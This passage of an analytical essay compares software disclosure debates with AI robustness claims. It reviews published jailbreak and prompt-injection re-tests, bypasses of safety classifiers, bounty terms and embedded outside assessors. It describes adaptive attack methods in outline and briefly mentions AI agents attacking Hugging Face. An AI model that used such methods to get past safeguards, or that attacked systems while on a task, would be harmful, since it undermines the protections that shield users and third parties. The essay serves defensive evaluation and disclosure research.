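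Users can act on the announcement by moving to the newer standards, even without knowing the details, and both companies brought forward their own moves to the first half of 2027. But because users don't know which algorithms are weak, they can't tell which systems to replace first. An organisation with 500 systems may spend months replacing the ones that were safe.

Secrecy will protect the old algorithms only until somebody else finds their weaknesses. Two companies had already made such discoveries independently, and in October the news that PHP had a serious flaw was enough to start a worldwide search for it. Cryptographers and attackers now know that the algorithms have weaknesses. They have much less information than the people searching for the PHP flaw, who could read the source code. But the algorithms will also take far longer to replace than PHP took to patch.

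## Tests of the robustness that AI defences claim

Schneier wanted researchers to publish exploit code because a vendor could otherwise call a flaw theoretical. A similar problem arises with AI models. Model developers and researchers who design defences for the models publish the success rates of attacks. A low rate may mean that the defence is strong, or only that nobody tried a good attack.

### How a robustness claim is made

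Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that makes the model produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions, such as to forward private files, in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

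A robustness claim is a developer's or author's statement of how well a model or defence withstands such attacks, often given as an attack success rate. The tester runs a set of attacks against the defended model and calculates the share that succeed, so two successes in 100 attacks give a rate of 2%. The party making the claim usually chooses the attacks, decides what counts as a success and sets the number of tries.

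Each choice can change the result greatly. Suppose an attack works one time in 100, at random. If the tester tries it once on each task, the success rate is 1%. If the tester tries it up to 100 times on each task and counts the task as lost after one success, the rate is 63%.

The result of a jailbreak test also depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Requests in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, a crude check that typically looks for stock phrases of refusal. When an AI model graded the answers by stricter rules, the rate was 2.7%. A careless test can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is, as well as much stronger.

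A fixed attack is a text that somebody wrote earlier, often to fool a different model. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Many researchers also use the term for attacks by someone who knows little about the defence but sees each failure and tries again.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Some added instructions to the model's prompt, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some used a separate filter to spot malicious text, and others relied on a check supposedly kept secret from attackers.

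The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods calculate which changes to a text would help the attacker, while reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error. In the third, an AI model searches for attacks by repeatedly revising earlier attempts. In the fourth, people devised the attacks, and more than 500 of them entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The automated search raised that rate to 96%. The paper that introduced Data Sentinel, one of the secret checks, had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed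 it in every case.

Reported attack success rates against the prompting defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. The fuller results depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The table shows the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which an attack succeeded, first with one fixed attack and then with a search of up to 800 tries.

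| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even with no defence added, so a researcher who tested a useless defence on it could have reported a perfect score.

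The table shows some defences doing better than the paper's text suggests. The text concludes that the prompting defences add no robustness, but Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This may be partly luck, since the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a good deal between runs. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

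Knowing how the defence worked helped the attackers, but only modestly, because repeated tries already succeeded in most scenarios without that knowledge. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about how MELON worked and in 95% with full knowledge.

People did better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But most individual attempts failed. With MELON in place, no more than 2.4% of contestants' submissions succeeded on any of the six models tested. A developer could truthfully report that MELON stopped more than 97% of attempts by people competing for money, even though contestants beat every challenge in the study. Their success on every challenge matters more than the 97% if attackers can easily keep trying and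 need to succeed only once.

The attackers had advantages that real ones may lack. When they attacked filters, their search received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial product might hide. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the model sets its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They noted that such designs suit a limited range of tasks. Their attacks broke all 12 defences they tested, but this does not mean that every kind of defence fails.

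### Weak testing and concealment

The gap between the old and new figures shows that the original tests were too weak. MetaSecAlign stopped 98% of the fixed attacks but only 4% of the adaptive ones, so it offered almost no protection against anyone willing to write a new attack.

The gap does not prove that anyone hid a weakness. A software vendor that sits on a private report knows about the flaw, but the researchers behind these defences may not have known about theirs. Many of the 12 defences came from academics who tested them by their field's usual methods and published their code, which they would be unlikely to do if they were hiding a fault. Nasr and colleagues blame the habits of reusing fixed sets of known attacks and running general-purpose attack programs with little computation. Researchers had made similar mistakes years earlier with defences for image classifiers. But an author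 can also get a flattering figure without hiding anything, by not looking for a stronger attack once the figure is good.

When Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, their listed affiliations included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of the products they broke, Model Armor, belongs to Google, so Google employees helped publish a weakness in their own company's product. This is evidence against a general policy of concealment among these companies, though it doesn't show what they find and keep to themselves.

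Nasr and colleagues defended publication much as Bugtraq's supporters had. They argued that without capable public attacks, people would keep deploying defences that only appeared to work.

### Re-tests of defences in 2026

Other teams got similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, who broke all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. In *One Step to the Side* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues surveyed 15 defences meant to stop people from retraining a model to behave harmfully, and devised one adaptive attack that broke defences of every type.

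Other re-tests found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers several of the same defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On one small model, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Against the three defences that had looked strongest, the rate reached at most 50%, well below the rates in the 2025 study. The paper also proposes its own defence, which creates an incentive to find fault with the others, so leniency is unlikely to explain the smaller gap. Weaker attacks or the choice of model could explain it.

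Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, allowed the attacker only ten tries, yet success rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. Their layered defence did best on both models they tested, but the attacker succeeded against it on up to 45% of harmful requests, and it increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. They reported these failures and released 664 successful attacks.

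Fixed tests can also mislead buyers about which product is safer. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes tests of seven AI models that browse the web for a user. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.59% of tasks with the model Kimi K2 and 2.05% with Anthropic's Sonnet 5, so Kimi K2 looked more than three times as safe. When the attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, the rates were 95.41% for Kimi K2 and 30.66% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's rate was 7.90% for attacks that tried to change something rather than just corrupt an answer.

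Newer models resist attacks better than older ones but are still not safe. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 tries, but 66% at the largest budget. The results also depend heavily on the attack program. An older one broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the new one broke 6 with just 25 tries.

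Two defences held up much better, and neither relied on the model to recognise an attack. One of them, Progent, checks what an AI agent tries to do against a set of rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a standard attack succeeded against it 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%. Progent's creators had reported between about 0.5% and 4.2% in their own adaptive tests, so the published claim held in this case. However, the paper warns that its single handmade adaptive attack may have been weak, and there is reason to take that warning seriously because the attack did worse than the standard one.

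The other success was a filter on the model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers tried to make models reveal protected information. Every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed, and the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If all the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would put the attacks' true success rate below about 0.02%, but the result doesn't rule out a method that nobody tried. Stopping particular information from leaving a system is also easier than recognising every harmful answer.

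### Anthropic's classifiers and Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Companies protect some of their models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. The best-documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Red-teamers, people a developer invites to attack its system, spent more than 3,700 hours on them and found only one fully successful attack.

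In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that succeeded against these classifiers and against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that the tests took place in November 2025, on the versions then protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 from misuse in biology. The GPT-5 test covered only the classifier, because the researchers got past the model's own refusals with a jailbreak that people had already found.

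Anthropic had meanwhile described a stronger system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions. Paid red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but according to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

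The evidence that the system improved is less conclusive than the hours of testing might imply, because red-teamers found few serious weaknesses. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the first new design. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this favourable to the new one would still occur by chance about one time in four.

In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that Boundary Point Jailbreaking got between 92% and 100% of queries past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models the classifier protected. The test used 25 biology questions and measured only the classifier, not the monitoring that Anthropic uses to catch attackers afterwards. Even so, announcing the attack in February had not been enough to get the vulnerability fixed.

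The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April 2026 testers at UK AISI needed no more than six hours to come up with a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The time an attack takes is a useful measure because it can show progress that a 100% success rate would hide. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, speaking from his work at UK AISI, said that its testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

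### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers against its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, describes a public contest in which people made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, though two attacks worked on particular tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that the contest was limited because contestants attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards, and could not automate their attacks or go back a step when the classifier blocked them.

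It also ran an adaptive test, in which an AI attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that 5.4% of tasks were completed with Fable 5 and 56.6% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

Outside testers obtained very different results. One unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no help with single-message harmful requests. UK AISI got answers to such requests within a few hours, using a jailbreak it developed for the purpose. After about two more days, it could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably complete a long one. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking without finding a universal jailbreak. The unnamed partner's result was accurate for known attacks but poorly predicted how the model would handle new ones. None of the tests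 contradicted the narrower claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published all these results in the same document.

Researchers at Amazon found another bypass soon after the launch, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the company had never claimed perfect resistance and had expected narrow jailbreaks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon's method had exposed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases, a figure that measures protection against one known attack. The classifier resembles a patch for a published exploit, such as Microsoft's SYSKEY, which L0pht soon bypassed with a different tool.

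Whether Amazon's finding counts as a serious failure depends on the definition. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale that assigns the lowest rating to any jailbreak that gives attackers no more capability than the tools they already have. The scale is a reasonable way to rank the harm from a bypass, but unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't measure how often the safeguard fails.

A larger outside test supports part of Anthropic's case. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests on many subjects and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Fixed disguises, such as putting the request in code, worked on Fable 5 in 0.04% of attempts, compared with 5.02% for an adaptive search. Requests for exploits or ransomware almost always failed, which is consistent with Anthropic's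 claims, but Franco used general attacks that were not designed to defeat Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers.

Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, did worse. When Franco combined the adaptive search with a method that rephrases a request persuasively, the attack success rate was 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. He had used a newer AI model to attack Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may reflect a stronger attacker. Customers can't assume that a robustness figure for one version of a model applies to the next, or that it will still apply to the same version once attackers have better tools.

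## Whether AI developers have the same incentive to understate weakness

Schneier argued that software vendors had an incentive to hide flaws because the flaws hurt customers more than vendors, and secrecy was cheaper than a patch. His argument didn't assume that vendors were unusually dishonest. AI developers with weak safeguards may be in a similar position. But jailbreaks and prompt injections differ from software flaws, and from each other, in who gets hurt and what the developer can do about it.

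### Who bears the harm

A prompt injection usually hurts the customer, who may lose private files, while the developer loses at most some business. Ben Liddicott's objection, that buyers who expect attacks will pay less, applies here only if customers know roughly how often the attacks succeed.

In a jailbreak the customer is the attacker, and the harm often falls on someone who has never dealt with the developer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) mentions intimate images made without the subject's consent among the harms that AI systems already cause. The person depicted can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor. Honest customers may prefer weaker safeguards, because strong ones often refuse more harmless requests, as the layered defence of Bayoumi and colleagues did.

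The market therefore puts less pressure on a developer to prevent jailbreaks than it put on Microsoft to protect passwords. Governments can apply that pressure instead. The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 must have harmed the company far more than an embarrassing post on Bugtraq harmed a software vendor.

### Hiding a weakness and not looking for one

The risk of such a penalty gives a developer a strong reason to repair a weakness, but also a reason to keep quiet about one it can't repair. It can keep quiet by hiding a weakness it has confirmed or by not testing for one it suspects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that admitting a suspected serious weakness would do the developer 10 units of harm through lost sales and official attention. If the developer confirms the weakness, hides it, and an outsider later exposes it, the harm is 100 units.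 If the developer never ran the test and can truthfully plead ignorance, exposure does only 30 units of harm.

| Chance that an outsider exposes the weakness | Admit it | Confirm and hide it | Never look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 15 |

If the chance of exposure is 20%, hiding the weakness isn't worth the risk, but the developer still does best by not looking for it. The developer would publish a low attack success rate from a weak test without lying. Looking for the weakness and admitting it becomes the best choice only when outsiders are quite likely to find it.

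The example leaves out the main benefit of looking for weaknesses, which is that the developer can fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI do pay people to attack their models. But the example fits the evidence from the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Weak testing was enough to explain the flattering figures for those defences, without any concealment.

### Proving that a jailbreak matters

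A jailbreak is easier to demonstrate than a buffer overflow, since anyone with an account can enter the text and read the answer. But it may work on one try and fail on the next. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also change it overnight, and outsiders then can't check whether the jailbreak ever worked.

Developers now tend to dispute a jailbreak's importance rather than its existence. Anthropic replied to Amazon that weaker models could do the same, which other people can check by trying those models. Checking is much harder when the dispute is about biology. To prove that a model gave accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus, a researcher would have to publish the instructions. L0pht's proof that Windows passwords were weak posed some risk to Windows users, but publishing these instructions would put everyone at risk.

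Rauch's argument that publication lets people protect themselves fails here too, because the possible victims of a biological attack have no vulnerable system to switch off. Prompt injection is again closer to an ordinary software flaw, because a company that learns of an attack can stop its agent from reading outside email until the developer responds.

### Whether attackers would find it anyway

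Attackers don't need to rediscover a particular jailbreak, because they can use a different one. UK AISI's testers had found a jailbreak for every system they tried, and Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, point out that many jailbreaks work on models from several developers.

When a model has many jailbreaks, secrecy is less useful, but so is publishing and repairing them one at a time. Suppose a model has 50 jailbreaks, all equally hard to find, and a determined user needs ten hours on average to find one. If a researcher publishes one, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. After that, finding another takes only about 12 minutes longer than before. If the developer instead makes a repair that removes 40 of the 50, the average search rises to 50 hours. Publication therefore helps much more if it leads the developer to repair a whole class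 of weaknesses.

Public disclosure doesn't always lead to a fix. Boundary Point Jailbreaking still worked on Anthropic's classifiers months after UK AISI announced it. Schneier assumed that the vendor could patch the flaw but needed pressure to do it. An AI developer may be unable to fully fix a jailbreak, however much it spends, and in that case a disclosure deadline only determines when attackers learn the method.

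Some models also take much longer to jailbreak than others. When an expert team needs days to break a safeguard, most people who want to misuse the model can't do it alone, so a published method gives them an ability they lacked. Publishing a method helps them very little if anyone can break the model in ten minutes.

### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for every user at once. The worked example for the economic models assumed that harm stops when the patch comes out, which was unrealistic for Windows but is nearly true of a hosted model. If a repair exists, the researcher can publish the details the same day with little danger to that model's users. Publication could still endanger other developers' models if the same attack works on them and those developers have not yet responded.

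Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer can't recall those copies, so a published attack will work on them for as long as people keep them. Publishing the attack can at most influence the developer's next release or persuade users to choose another model. Keeping it secret also achieves little, since anyone can experiment on a private copy without the developer seeing. Users can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, and the available defences against retraining have done badly.

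OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that when the company released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained a model for harmful use to estimate how dangerous the model could become in the worst case. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A company trying to understate the model's dangers would probably not have started by assuming that its safeguards would fail.

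### Terms of use and bounties

Unlike most Bugtraq researchers, people who test hosted models depend on the developer's permission. SNOsoft could test Tru64 on its own machine, and HP could only threaten legal action afterwards. An AI developer can see unusual queries as they arrive and close the account. Longpre and Appel write that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and that reading these terms broadly can deter researchers from looking for flaws. They add that independent testers lack legal protection, so many report nothing, or tell only one developer when others have the same problem.

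Developers have good reasons for some of these rules. A thousand automated requests for malware look the same whether they come from a researcher or a criminal. But a rule written to stop criminals also reduces the chance that an outsider will expose a weakness. In the invented example, a lower chance of exposure strengthened the incentive to stay ignorant of weaknesses.

Bug bounties reward outsiders for finding flaws, but the developer usually controls when they can publish their findings. OpenAI asks people who report ordinary vulnerabilities in its systems not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, and promises to keep their reports confidential too. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, researchers in a programme that OpenAI runs through Bugcrowd may test within its scope, but must keep what they find secret until OpenAI authorises disclosure, typically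 within 90 days. That resembles Project Zero's old deadline, except that the vendor decides when the findings can be published.

OpenAI later opened a separate programme for harmful behaviour by its AI products. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, it covers text that hijacks an AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half of the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could do real damage. An attack that works 40% of the time would not qualify, yet if each try is independent, an attacker who sends it five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

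None of these rules proves an intention to mislead, since a vendor that controls the publication date may still publish promptly. The developers' own reports are also evidence against a general suspicion that they mislead. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 included UK AISI's jailbreak and the limits of the company's own contest, and OpenAI includes summaries of outside tests in its system cards. But readers can't know what else a developer found and left out of a voluntary report.

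### The three proposals of Longpre and colleagues

Longpre, Klyman and 32 co-authors make three proposals for giving AI the reporting arrangements that software security built up over decades. The co-authors include people from Google and Microsoft, and from Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which are in the business of running bounty programmes and would gain from more of them.

The first is a standard report for AI flaws, together with rules of engagement for the people who look for them. In the form Longpre and Appel describe, the researcher names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy the system violated. The researcher also records when the test took place, because a hosted model may have changed by the time anyone reads the report. For harmful answers, the researcher should also report how often they occur, because a jailbreak that works three times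 in 1,000 and one that works 900 times can look identical in a screenshot.

Their second proposal is that developers run disclosure programmes covering safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and give researchers a legal safe harbour. The developer would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the rules of engagement. Under such a promise, HP could not have threatened prison over a published exploit if the researcher had followed the rules. The promise would not oblige a developer to publish anything.

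The third proposal does more to limit the developer's control. A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and pass them to everyone who needs to act, including model developers, companies that build products on the models, the sites that host them, and government agencies. It would tell the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests for extensions. As with CERT/CC, someone other than the product's seller would choose the publication date.

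A centre would also help with jailbreaks that work on several models. If a researcher tells only one developer, and publishes once that developer has a fix, the other developers learn of the attack at the same time as attackers. But Cavusoglu and colleagues found that when several vendors share a flaw, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it, and a centre would face the same problem.

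Developers have adopted these ideas unevenly. OpenAI's bounty for harmful behaviour widens the scope of its programme, much as the second proposal recommends. SecurityBrief UK described it as a separate public reporting channel and part of a broader change in how AI companies define product risk. OpenAI's older programme protects researchers who test within its scope, but this protection is narrower than a safe harbour for all good-faith research. Nobody seems to have built the coordination centre. The largest change since 2025 is that developers have let selected outsiders work inside their companies, which was not central to the plan by Longpre and colleagues.

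### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside assessors usually worked under strict confidentiality. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with them. One required the assessor to submit any publication for written approval, and treated both the output of unreleased models and the assessor's work based on it as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for accuracy and confidentiality, and that payment never depended on the results. It had allowed several critical groups to publish, but an assessor who found a serious weakness could not have told the public without permission.

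On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a looser arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that it can show the material to outsiders who then publish their conclusions. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

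OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can ask for redactions and for a delay before publication. The terms differ in ways that affect how much the public will learn.

| Arrangement | Control over publication | What the assessor can reveal about its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A contract excerpted by OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI must approve any publication in writing | The contract's own terms are confidential |
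| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Whether METR thinks a redaction is justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused requests affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI refused |

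Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's examples, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners answer to a government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

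OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

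Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges the pilot's limits. The nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, beginning in early December, and Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can take disputes about redactions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report, while the public will get only the redacted version.

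The right to describe restrictions is a weak form of the threat that Schneier wanted researchers to keep. A company that refuses access to embarrassing records can expect the published report to mention the refusal. Apollo Research's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), called this right essential to the pilot. Apollo has already used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the work in ways that might prevent a definite finding.

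### What access has revealed so far

The first big test of such access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work rather than resistance to attack. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the redaction rights it had announced three weeks earlier covered only narrow categories. The assessment may have fallen under different terms from those announced.

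Even so, METR found something that outsiders could not have discovered by attacking the model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

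Anthropic's public statement was literally accurate but more reassuring than the private figures. A developer can describe its safeguards in the same way, for example by reporting the share of attempts they stopped but not how often persistent attackers got through. The case shows that an assessor with access to internal records can catch a flattering description without publishing an attack, though it doesn't show that developers often write such descriptions.

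The new agreements will do little to check claims about jailbreaks. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether its models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether its monitoring would detect it if they didn't. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work. Customers who want to know how well a model resists outside attackers still depend on the developer's tests, bodies such as UK AISI, and published research.

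### Public attacks or independent access

The first argument for public attacks is that more people can take part. Longpre and Appel count thousands of independent researchers who could help find flaws, whereas Anthropic let in six. Nobody has to approve those researchers, and a company can't end their work by declining to renew an agreement. Longpre and Appel reserve "third-party" for research done without a contract with the developer. By that definition, the assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to contractors than to the people who posted on Bugtraq.

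Customers can also rerun a published attack program against each new version of a model, much as administrators did with exploit code. An assessor's report describes only the versions that existed at the time of the assessment, and robustness can fall from one version to the next. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that reviewers use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that testing a model alone may miss the effect of the software around it.

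Supporters of access can reply that public attackers see only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot inspect by chatting with a model. Apollo's point about timing holds even though the company would gain business from wider access.

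Access also lets a tester prove a weakness exists without revealing how to exploit it. The public could learn that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 without seeing the jailbreak itself. This avoids the problem faced by buyers of Intel's encryption system, who could not check Niels Ferguson's claim of a flaw because he withheld the details. It works only if the tester is competent, has no reason to please the company, and can publish the result without the company's approval.

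The arguments for publishing the attack itself are fairly strong for prompt injection, because customers bear the harm, can test their own products and can limit what an agent does. They are weaker for jailbreaks that give real help with a biological weapon. In those cases, the public needs to know how long the safeguard lasted and who broke it, but has little use for the jailbreak text.

No study seems to have compared how accurately developers describe their models' robustness with and without public attacks. The re-tests of published defences come closest, but they measure how wrong the old claims were, not what the same people would have claimed if strong attacks had already been public. Comparing claims from before and after the release of an attack program would not isolate the effect of public pressure, because an honest developer would use the program to test its model better and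 so make more accurate claims even if it felt no pressure.

A better study would give the same attack to two groups of developers, telling one that the details would stay private and the other that they would be published on a fixed date. Independent testers would then test each model and compare the results with what its developer had told customers. Both groups would know equally well how to test their models, so any difference between them would be due to the prospect of publication. Weld Pond made a rough version of this comparison in 2000 when he described how vendors treated L0pht.
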